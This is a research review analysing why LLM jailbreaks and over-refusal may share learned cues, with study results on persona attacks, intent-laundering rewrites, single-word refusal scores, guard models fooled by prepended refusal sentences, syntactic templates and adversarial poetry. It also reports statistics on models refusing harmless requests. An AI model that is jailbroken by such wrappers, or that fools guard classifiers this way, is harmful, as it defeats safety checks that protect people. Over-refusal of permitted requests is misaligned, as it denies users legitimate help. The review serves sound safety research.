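A link like this could arise because the people who write harmful test prompts reuse a few sentence patterns. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who starts from balanced examples and discards a fraction $r$ of those in which a word appears with the unexpected label. The word then appears with the expected label $1/(2-r)$ of the time, or 83% if $r$ is 0.8. This rate doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data the same way doesn't help.

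Training can favor such links because they improve accuracy on the training data. In the invented example, refusing exactly when the phrase appears gives the right response to 10,300 of the 11,000 prompts, or 94%, compared with 91% for always answering. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, for a simpler kind of model, relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on new data drawn from the same source. A benchmark built like the training set would therefore not reveal the problem.

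In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might learn a prompt's incidental cues, such as keywords and formatting, rather than its intent. The cues are simpler, so the model learns them first. Once it can get most responses right using cues, few errors remain to push it towards learning intent. This is plausible, though their mathematical support for it is a heuristic analysis of a simplified model.

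### Refusal triggers, compliance triggers and gaps

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use the term refusal trigger for a harmless cue that a model has learned to associate with refusal. A compliance trigger would be the reverse, a harmless cue that makes the model more likely to answer. A gap is different because the model has learned no association at all. We can add the other two to the invented dataset, where the overall refusal rate is 9%:

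| Feature of the prompt | Refused prompts with it | Answered prompts with it | Refusal rate with it | What an attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk me through" (refusal trigger) | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 10,000 | 67% | Leaves it out |
| Encyclopedia format (compliance trigger) | 5 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.2% | Adds it |
| Base64 (gap) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 10,000 | Undefined | Uses it |

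A model that has learned to treat a phrase as a refusal trigger can refuse a harmless request that contains it, and may answer a harmful one that doesn't. Over-refusal and jailbreaks can therefore come from the same association.

Wei and colleagues saw something close to a refusal trigger in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. A jailbreak using a persona called AIM succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. But with AIM and one other persona prompt, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". Its refusals seem to have depended on the role-play text rather than the question. Still, both prompts included instructions to behave immorally, which are a better reason for suspicion than the phrase "walk me through".

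Mismatched generalisation, as Wei and colleagues define it, refers to a gap in the coverage of refusal training and doesn't imply that the model learned anything wrong. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a similar distinction in general machine learning between diversity shift, in which inputs are of kinds absent from the model's training, and correlation shift, in which a spurious link from training changes or reverses. *OoD-Bench* (2021) found that most methods for making models robust don't handle both shifts equally well. Developers might likewise need broader training coverage to fix a gap and rebalanced examples to fix a misleading cue.

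The same attack can fit either description. Wei and colleagues list replacing "steal" with "pilfer" under mismatched generalisation, reasoning that refusal training didn't cover the rarer word. But the model may have learned to refuse at the word "steal", in which case the substitution removed the trigger. To test this, a researcher could ask the model how a runner steals second base. If it refuses that question more often than a version without "steal", the word itself makes refusal more likely. If it answers both normally, a gap in refusal training is the better explanation.

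Compliance triggers and gaps are harder to separate. One approach is to add the suspected cue to a plain harmful request, leaving the request intact so that the prompt still contains a form the model has learned to refuse. A drop in refusals suggests that the cue itself triggers compliance. But the combination may be unlike anything in refusal training, so the result isn't decisive without the kind of counts in the table.

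Examining a model's activations also may not show whether a jailbreak works through a compliance trigger or a gap in safety training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) trained models on an artificial language with known safe and unsafe instructions, and found that jailbreak inputs produced activations more like those of safe inputs than unsafe ones. A trigger could produce this similarity by making a request look safe, and a gap could produce it because nothing about the request looks unsafe to the model.

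### Four tests

Evidence for an unintended association is strongest when it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Researchers can trace the cue to the training data, where it goes with refusals or answers more often than its meaning warrants.
2. Changing only the cue, with the user's intent fixed, changes the model's behaviour.
3. The model's internals respond to the cue, and altering that response alters the behaviour.
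4. Retraining without the correlation removes the effect.

Checking the first condition requires access to the training data, which few companies give. The condition also isn't enough on its own, because a model may not learn every correlation in that data.

The second asks for a controlled experiment. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *A Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security*, measure the result as an average causal effect:

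$$\text{effect of the cue} = P(\text{refusal with the cue put in}) - P(\text{refusal with the cue left out})$$

To measure a cue's effect, the experimenter has to add it to or remove it from the same prompts, because prompts that happen to contain it may differ from the rest in other ways. If the model refuses 70 of 100 requests with the cue and 50 of the same 100 without it, the cue raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points.

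Keeping intent fixed is difficult because a new word often changes what the user is asking for. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) collected pairs in which a model refused a plain request but answered the same request inside a jailbreak. However, a role-play wrapper contains dozens of possible cues, and the pairs don't show which one mattered.

Detecting the cue with a probe is only a first step toward meeting the third condition. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) edited the model's activations, searching for the smallest set of interpretable changes that would restore refusal for each successful jailbreak. They needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. A result like this identifies what an attack changed inside the model, but it can't show whether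 the model learned that response by accident.

Retraining is the most demanding condition because it must remove the correlation without changing anything else. In the invented dataset, the developer could reword 570 of the 600 refused prompts that contain the phrase, leaving it in 3% of both refused and answered prompts. Refusal would then follow the phrase 9% of the time, the same as the base rate. Training the model to refuse the attack wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, since that could help against any jailbreak, whatever its cause. The developer would also need to retrain more than one model, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing only the pretraining run can change which jailbreaks work.

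*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting all four. It studies guard models, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers, rather than chatbots themselves. In one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". That's unsurprising, but a guard could learn from it that an answer containing a polite refusal is safe whatever else it says.

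The researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of answers known to be harmful and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard, which was trained on that training set, changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the answers with at least one of three such sentences. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, had the same effect on 0.7%. Feng and colleagues then suppressed a few internal components in seven guard models. The average rate of these errors fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the models kept most of their ordinary accuracy.

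The evidence is weakest on retraining. Two guards trained on a wider range of safe answers were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. But these guards also differed from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data as well as retraining WildGuard on corrected data would.

### Attacks on intended abilities

A high attack success rate doesn't meet any of the four conditions. Suppose that putting requests in a play succeeds 90% of the time. The play differs from the plain request in length, layout, characters and stated purpose, so the success rate doesn't show which of these is the cue. It also doesn't show what was in the training data or what happens inside the model, and measuring it involves no retraining. Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in a drug trial, which don't by themselves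 establish that one treatment is better than another. Even a trial that does establish this may not show how the drug works.

An attack can also exploit an ability that developers wanted. If a user shows a model three film reviews labelled "good" or "bad" and then a fourth without a label, the model can supply the missing one. Learning from examples in this way is one of the most useful things language models do. An attacker can use the same ability by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. These examples change the model's behaviour and presumably its activations, so the attack could meet the second and third conditions. But developers wanted the model to follow examples. Retraining it not to might stop the attack, but the model could then no longer label the fourth review.

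*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that some models are trained specifically to adopt assigned roles. When a persona attack works on such a model, we can't assume that an accident of the training data is responsible. The model might also have learned an accidental association, for instance that text laid out as a script nearly always gets an answer. To test for this, a researcher could keep the role and rewrite the script as ordinary prose. If the attack then failed, the layout had contributed to its success.

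## Do models refuse harm or the words that go with it?

If a model has learned to refuse any request that contains an alarming word such as "steal", that one fault could cause both over-refusal and jailbreaks that work by rewording the request.

But either mistake can occur without the other. Imagine a model that adds some points if a request is harmful and some points if it contains alarming words, and refuses when the total is above 2:

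| Points for harm | Points for alarming words | Harmless request with alarming words | Harmful request without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Refuses (mistake) | Answers (mistake) |
| 3 | 3 | Refuses (mistake) | Refuses |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Answers | Answers (mistake) |

All three versions refuse a harmful request in alarming words and answer a harmless one without them, so a test that uses only those two kinds of request can't distinguish them. If harm and alarming words are each enough to cause a refusal, the model over-refuses, but rewording a harmful request won't jailbreak it. Over-refusal therefore doesn't show that a model is easy to jailbreak by rewording requests. Researchers have to vary harm and wording separately to find out, but most studies vary only one.

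### The harmless parts of harmful prompts

Xue and colleagues looked for refusal triggers in training data. They gave GPT-4o harmful prompts from a safety dataset and asked it to list the harmless events in each one, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events and drop the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and fetching documents lawfully. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten prompt, the researchers repeated the extraction.

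They then did refusal training on a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training somebody had removed. In one run the model saw only harmful prompts with refusals. In another it also saw ordinary requests with helpful answers, from a public dataset called Alpaca. To find out how closely a request had to resemble the training prompts, they had GPT-4o reword the harmless remnants more and more loosely. The table shows how often the model refused:

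| Harmless request | Before refusal training | Refusals only | Refusals and ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original remnant | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same events, new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. In the last column, which is more informative, refusals fell as the requests became less like the training prompts. Changing the words alone made almost no difference, and refusals fell only when the requests also left out the events. So this model seems to have linked refusal more to the things that harmful prompts mention, such as offices and filing cabinets, than to particular words.

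Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones should break these links better than the ordinary training data did, if that data failed because it was about other things. Xue and colleagues replaced roughly 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the remnants, each with a helpful answer. Refusals of everyday chat prompts fell from 57.2% to 21.1%, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, harmless prompts that look harmful, fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. Similarity to the harmful prompts mattered too. When the researchers built the examples from the loosest rewordings instead, the model refused 60.3% of the everyday prompts.

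The new data that brought this improvement also raised the attack success rate, from 1.4% to 8.0% on plain harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and from 0% to 2.1% on another benchmark. The rise could mean that the model had been refusing some harmful requests because of their harmless content, or that it had become less likely to refuse anything. The model with Alpaca data also refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about crime, so the new data probably fixed some indiscriminate refusal.

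Xue and colleagues tested their method on two models with five sets of harmless prompts. In their table of results for this kind of training, refusals ended above the level before refusal training in nine of the ten cases and equal to it in one, although they write that the method brings refusals below that level. On the everyday prompts, for instance, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 5% to 21.1%. They counted refusals by keyword, which can miss a polite evasion.

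### Taking the alarming words out of the benchmarks

If models respond to words, the benchmarks that measure refusal may be misleading, because many of their prompts use very alarming language. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined two of the most widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Phrases such as "without getting caught" recur in their prompts, though few criminals would write that way. The prompts also repeat each other. By a standard measure of similarity, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set.

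Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, leaving 207 prompts, and kept all 200 from HarmBench. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each prompt to remove overtly negative wording while preserving what the user wanted, and sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rewrites raised the mean attack success rate from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. The rate rose by a similar amount on StrongREJECT, a benchmark they hadn't used in designing the method. They conclude that alarming words account for most of the refusals.

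The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the rewriting could change the setting as well as the words, moving the scene from the real world to a fictional one, such as a game. Fiction is itself a jailbreak technique, and the main results don't separate its effect from that of the new wording. It would have helped to also test each prompt with the original words in a fictional setting and with neutral words in the real world.

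The scoring also has a weakness, because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. Its safety verdicts matched the majority of three human experts on 90% of 100 sampled responses, but most of those responses belonged to one class, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would also have agreed often. However, Golchin and Wetter scored answers to the rewritten prompts more strictly than answers to the originals, since an answer to a rewritten prompt had to be both unsafe and usable in practice to count as a success.

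Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if developers decide public safety datasets aren't good enough. That is a reason to replicate the study, but it doesn't explain the results. A rise of around 80 points on AdvBench is too large to be explained by a judge that disagrees with people one time in ten. The rewritten requests clearly got past these models, all of which are now at least several months old, but it's much less clear how much of the effect came from removing the words associated with harm. Since every request in the study was harmful, the results can't show whether the same words would make the models refuse harmless requests.

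### Scoring one word at a time

Changing a single word in a prompt isolates the cause of a refusal better than rewriting the whole prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much individual words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They began with 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pairing a word such as "bomb" with a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the model's activations just before it began its answer. Subtracting the neutral version from the harmful one and averaging over all the pairs gave a direction in activation space. A word's refusal score is how far adding it moves the activations along that direction:

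$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{48\,\sigma}\sum_{p=1}^{48} \left(h_{p+w} - h_p\right)\cdot u$$

Here $h_p$ is the activation for prompt $p$, $h_{p+w}$ is the activation with word $w$ added, $u$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\sigma$ puts the scores in units of the normal spread between prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words this way for their main model, Qwen3.5-4B. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. Words for literary styles and tones scored lowest, and adding them made refusal less likely.

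The scores also predicted behaviour on words and prompts that the researchers hadn't used to make them. In all eight models, words with higher scores caused more refusals. The rankings varied between models, but 60 words were in the top 1% for every model.

Zhang and colleagues took 130 prompts from a harmful set that all eight models had answered and added an unrelated harmful word to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate chat, Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the inserted word as out of place. But when ten of the highest-scoring words made it refuse harmless prompts, it treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of its refusals. These refusals may therefore be a sensible response to a misread request.

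Replacing a word with a synonym avoids most of this problem. In each harmless prompt from OR-Bench-Hard, Zhang and colleagues replaced the word with the highest refusal score with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word with a score near zero. A similar swap in harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points.

This is the most direct evidence that the two mistakes share a cause, because the same one-word edit affected both. The evidence on jailbreaks is weak, though. On harmful prompts, the edit made the models refuse less often but rarely produced dangerous answers, and the measured harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only when the model explicitly said that it couldn't or wouldn't help, so some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been vague or harmless.

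It's also debatable whether the links on the harmful side are unintended. In harmful prompts, the word that Zhang and colleagues singled out usually named the harm. For about a quarter of these prompts, that word had no harmless-sounding synonym. Such a word is fairly good evidence of harm, as the name of a nerve agent is.

Two language models checked that the replacements kept the meaning, but no people did. The study also used only finished models, so, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that safety training created the sensitivity to words. It provides good evidence on two of the four tests for an unintended association, changing the cue and examining the model's internals, but it doesn't examine the training data or retrain a model.

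These results make it less likely that wording alone explains Golchin and Wetter's findings. Replacing the most alarming word lowered refusals by at most 23 points, while rewriting the whole prompt in Golchin and Wetter's study raised attack success by around 70 to 80 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures. Still, if wording does explain the larger effect, it must come from many words combined.

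### Separating harm from wording

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and wording independently, having fixed the design before running the experiment. Each of the four groups had 120 prompts, and the models were small. They refused these shares:

| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests | 59% | 8% |

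These results match the imaginary model that refuses a request if it is harmful or contains alarming words. Alarming words raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 51 points, so over-refusal was common, but removing those words from harmful requests didn't get any of them answered.

A refusal rate of 100% can hide the effect of alarming words, because they can't raise it any further. In Kwon's second test, where no rate reached 100%, the refusal rate was 66% for harmful requests with alarming words, 59% for harmful requests without them, and 12% for harmless requests with them. Removing the harm therefore lowered the rate by 54 points, compared with 7 points for removing the words.

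Kwon concludes that refusal mainly follows harm and that wording has a real but smaller effect. If that holds more widely, over-refusal tells us little about how easy a model is to jailbreak by rewording. But the evidence is limited. Kwon is an independent researcher who worked mostly with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and he counted refusals by matching stock phrases. Some of his harmful prompts avoided alarming words, but he didn't optimize their wording as an attacker might.

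Kwon trained a probe to distinguish AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions using a model's activations, then tested it on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for comparison, unsafe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's average score was 0.97 for AdvBench requests, 0.49 for the unsafe XSTest questions and 0.21 for the harmless ones. The probe scored the unsafe questions higher than the harmless ones that sounded dangerous, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words. But it gave harmful requests much lower scores when their phrasing differed from AdvBench's.

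Training the probe on harmful prompts from several sources made it catch more of the unsafe questions, but also raised the share of harmless XSTest questions it flagged from 12% to 64%. This shows how hard it is to learn to recognize harm from examples without also learning how people usually phrase harmful requests. The numbers don't measure the model's own mistakes, because the probe isn't what makes the model refuse.

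### Refusals that all begin the same way

Developers choose both the prompts and the refusals in training data. Many of these refusals begin with a stock sentence, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", and then explain the reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the stock sentence makes models rely more on alarming words.

Researchers trained versions of four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests. For one version of each model, the refusals began with a stock sentence and continued with an explanation. For another, the refusals contained only the explanation, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal and can lead to prison. The harmful requests were the same for both versions.

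Llama 3.1 answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions with the stock sentence and 71% without it. It answered 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests in either case, but on a second benchmark of harmful requests, the rate rose from 2% to 6% when the sentence was removed. The other three models also answered many more harmless questions without the sentence.

A likely reason is that the stock sentence is the right way to begin for every harmful request in the training set, so the model can predict it from whatever words those requests have in common. An explanation has to fit the particular request. Kim and Kim tried several variations on Llama 3.1 that support this account:

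| Training responses to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then explanation | 55% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% |

The friendly opening did almost as much damage as the refusal, so the apology can't be the whole problem. If a fixed opening appears only after harmful requests, the model can associate it with their wording. Length doesn't explain the differences either, because one-sentence explanations kept most of the advantage despite being about as long as the stock refusals.

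Kim and Kim also planted links between refusals and particular words. They chose five keywords and trained a separate model for each, adding the stock sentence only to responses where the request contained that keyword. About 51 of the 256 responses had it each time. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each keyword. The table shows how many Llama answered:

| Keyword | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals after this keyword |
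|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

For every keyword, the model with the planted link answered fewer of those questions than any other model. Some of the drops are small, such as the three-question drop for "kill". For "money", the rate fell to 42% even when the stock sentence followed a different keyword, so most of that drop wasn't specific to the planted link. This is still some of the best evidence that refusal training can link a word to refusal, because the researchers put the link into the data themselves and then measured its effect.

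Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied a similar link between openings and reasoning in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Many worked solutions in Olmo 3's training data begin with "Okay". The researchers changed "okay" to "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model from an intermediate version. When they made its answers to maths problems begin with "Chicken", it got 37.2% right, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. An opening can therefore strongly affect what follows simply because of the text it appeared with in training. They also report that different openings lead to different patterns of refusing and answering, and that these patterns match different types of training data.

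Kim and Kim's results are evidence against the idea that over-refusal and jailbreaks both come from models' dependence on alarming words. If removing the stock sentence reduced that dependence, it should also have made the models harder to jailbreak by avoiding those words. Over-refusal fell sharply, but vulnerability to jailbreaks hardly changed. On four benchmarks that include jailbreak-style prompts, the average attack success rate was 21% with the stock sentence and 20% without it for Llama, and 16% and 15% for Mistral. The benchmarks mix many kinds of prompt, so the average could hide an improvement against rewording alone, but the simplest version of the theory predicts a larger change.

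### When a refusal phrase signals safety

Models can also learn to associate words with safety. One example is WildGuard, a guard model whose training set labelled every refusal of a harmful prompt "unharmful". Feng and colleagues found almost the same imbalance in the training set for GuardReasoner, another family of guard models, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "harmful". At least one of three added refusal sentences changed the larger GuardReasoner model's verdict on 16.0% of harmful answers, and the smaller model's verdict on 21.7%.

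The effect depends on more than a single word. Feng and colleagues added pieces of a refusal to the start of harmful answers and counted how often WildGuard changed its verdict to unharmful. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed none of the verdicts. "I cannot" changed 4.6%, the complete sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%, and a version that began with an apology changed 37.7%. So the guard seems to respond to how fully the text expresses a refusal, which is a poor sign of safety when a harmful answer follows.

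The position of the refusal sentence made only a modest difference. On a second test set, the sentence fooled WildGuard 59.4% of the time at the end of the answer and 54.8% of the time at the start, even though the guard's input included the whole harmful answer in both cases.

The guards made many of these errors without classifying the answer as a refusal, so confusion with refusals is probably not the full explanation. Feng and colleagues checked this using five of the guards, which give a separate verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, it also made the guard relabel the answer as a refusal in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. Suppressing the components behind the errors changed the guards' detection of genuine refusals by at most 2.1 points on a standard accuracy measure, so the guards evidently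 didn't need the faulty link to detect them.

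## Why do style, sentence pattern and language matter?

Besides replacing alarming words, a user can reword a request by changing its sentence pattern, tense, literary form or language. If one of these changes makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, the model may have learned an unintended association between that form and compliance, or its refusal training may not have generalised to that form (mismatched generalisation).

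The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model learned an association, the effect should depend on which forms appeared in the training data and what followed them. If there is only a gap in training, almost any unfamiliar form should work as long as the model can understand it, and the weakness should shrink as training covers more forms.

### Sentence patterns

Shaib and colleagues tested the association claim most directly by studying syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a dataset. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is meaningless but follows the same template, and a trained model still answered "France". The model may therefore be relying on the template to choose its answer.

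To test whether models learn such links, the researchers built a dataset in which they controlled them. They took facts about 10,225 subjects from Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, and gave each kind of fact its own template. The templates described two things only as associated, so no word like "located" revealed the kind of fact. The researchers then trained three sizes of Olmo 2, an earlier model family from the developers of Olmo 3, on 21,606 examples.

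In the in-domain test, the model had to complete a fact in the template that training had used for that kind of fact. In the cross-domain test, it had to complete the same fact in a template that belonged to another kind, for example naming a country in the sentence pattern for genres. The researchers also varied the words. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer this often:

| Version of the sentence | In-domain | Cross-domain |
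|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms, same template | 91% | 43% |
| Words of opposite meaning, same template | 90% | 49% |
| Random words, same template | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 75% | 63% |

The model learned to link templates with kinds of fact. Reversing the meaning of a sentence barely affected accuracy as long as the template matched, but a template from elsewhere cut accuracy by about 40 points. The larger 13-billion-parameter version did no better, falling from 94% to 40% on the exact wording. The row for random words shows that nonsense usually stopped the model from answering correctly, so the Paris example ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?") is not typical.

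It's less clear that the model did anything wrong. Because the sentences were so neutral, the template was a good clue, and sometimes perhaps the only one, to which fact about a subject was needed. The experiment shows that a model can learn a link between grammar and subject matter when the data contain a very strong one, but ordinary training data are messier.

Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in finished models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, switching from in-domain to cross-domain templates lowered accuracy on the synonym versions from 85% to 48% for Olmo 2 and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. But the researchers didn't know exactly which templates the models had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as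 cross-domain if it didn't. This method causes some of the drop by itself, because a model that gets a question wrong will often get a lightly reworded version wrong too. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 "speculative" because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

The refusal study used Olmo 2, whose post-training data are public. The template behind "Can you guide me on how to" occurs 87 times in the part of that data from WildJailbreak. The researchers took a second template, which occurs 54 times, from a set of reasoning exercises that contains no refusals. The model refused reworded versions of a request about how to "bomb" a job interview when they kept the first template, but answered the request when it used the second.

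They then took 1,000 harmful requests, added text in a reasoning or maths template before or after each one, and counted refusals. Without the added text, Olmo 2 refused 40% of the requests.

| Version of the added text | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms, same template | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
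| Words of opposite meaning, same template | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words, same template | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

Refusals fell very sharply, from 40% to 2.5%, even though the full request was still there, as would be expected if the template triggered compliance. The maths results are much harder to explain this way, because a template from an ordinary maths exercise ought to signal compliance about as well as one from a reasoning exercise. Shaib and colleagues write that maths templates also reduce refusals, but in their table these templates raised refusals in eight of ten conditions.

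The synonym row is also evidence against grammar being the cue. If grammar were the cue, synonyms should have worked about as well as the exact wording, because they keep both the template and the meaning. They lowered refusals by only four points when placed before the request, slightly less than a paraphrase that did not use the template. Most of the effect seems to come from the particular words of the training phrase.

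Those words also change the task. The reasoning phrase asks for a question and a train of thought that would lead to a given answer, which a model can provide without helping anyone cause harm. The researchers give examples of harmful answers, but across the thousand requests they measured only whether the model refused.

This evidence supports the claim that a phrase never paired with refusals in training data can sharply reduce refusals in a model trained on those data. That claim is narrower than the one about syntax. Shaib and colleagues traced the phrase to the data and changed it in controlled ways, which partly meets two of the four tests for an unintended association. They didn't examine the model's internals during refusals or retrain it without the 54 examples. Even the first test can't be applied to GPT-4o-mini, which also answered the interview question in the second template,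 because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data.

### Verse

Poetry changes far more of a prompt than its grammar. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that each ended in a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models. Their harmless stand-in for these poems describes a baker's secret oven and then asks for the method of making a layered cake. They also had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful prose prompts from a standard benchmark into verse, and sent both versions to every model. A panel of three language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. These are the attack success rates for some of the models:

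| Model | Prose | Automatic verse | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 55.4% | 90% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 9.7% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

A model's safety on prose prompts was a poor predictor of its safety on verse. Qwen3-Max gave fewer unsafe answers to prose prompts than most of the other models, but more than half of its answers to verse were unsafe. Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer on verse than on prose. Some companies' models resisted verse well, which suggests that refusal training can extend to it. Those companies may have trained on more varied harmful prompts, or their models may be better at judging the meaning of a request. The study can't distinguish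 between these explanations.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist poems because they can't decode the metaphors. Results for the GPT-5 family are consistent with this: the handwritten poems succeeded 10% of the time against the full model, and 5% and 0% of the time against the two smaller ones. But there were only 20 poems, so each of those drops represents a single poem. Other families don't follow the pattern. For example, automatically generated verse worked on 69% of requests to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 55% for the larger Qwen3-Max.

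The handwritten poems look more effective than the automatic ones, especially against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two sets contain different requests. The handwritten poems are about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, while the benchmark also covers subjects such as defamation and copyright. Bisconti and colleagues report no prose results for the handwritten set, so we can't say how much of the 62% is due to verse. A later study by several of the same researchers gives some reason to doubt that most of it is. The study included 20 hand-labelled pairs of poems and prose versions on the same four kinds of risk. Qwen3-14B, the model tested, gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions.

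The 1,200 pairs are better evidence, but the two halves of each pair differ in more than verse. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objects that the study doesn't control for metre, rhyme, figures of speech or the complexity of the vocabulary, so nobody can say which of them matters. Queiroz also points out that it is circular to have language models both write the poems and judge the answers. DeepSeek-R1 did both and was also one of the 25 target models.

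The later study, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), tried to isolate the effect of each poetic device on Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. The researchers edited 30 pairs one device at a time, removing the device from poems that had produced unsafe answers and adding it to prose that the model had refused. If rhyme caused the jailbreak, for example, removing it should have restored the refusal, and adding it to prose should have produced an unsafe answer.

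No single device was necessary or sufficient. On average, an edit changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led to refusals for five of the 30 poems, and adding it to prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers. But the researchers attribute those seven changes to the softer words they had substituted for openly harmful ones to make the lines rhyme, not to the rhyme itself.

They then swapped vocabulary directly, moving the harmful terms from each prose prompt into its poem and removing them from the prose. This changed the outcomes consistently, but substituting moderately neutral words didn't. So part of the apparent effect of style again comes from alarming words. This is unsurprising, since the model that did the automatic rewriting was instructed to mask the original request.

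Style may still contribute. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that these prompts work through many small irregularities together with softened vocabulary, and they note that folktales work slightly better than poems. In Zhang and colleagues' scores for single words, words for literary styles and tones were among those that made refusal less likely. This hints at a learned link between literary language and compliance, although adding a word such as "sonnet" to the end of a prompt is very different from writing the prompt as a sonnet.

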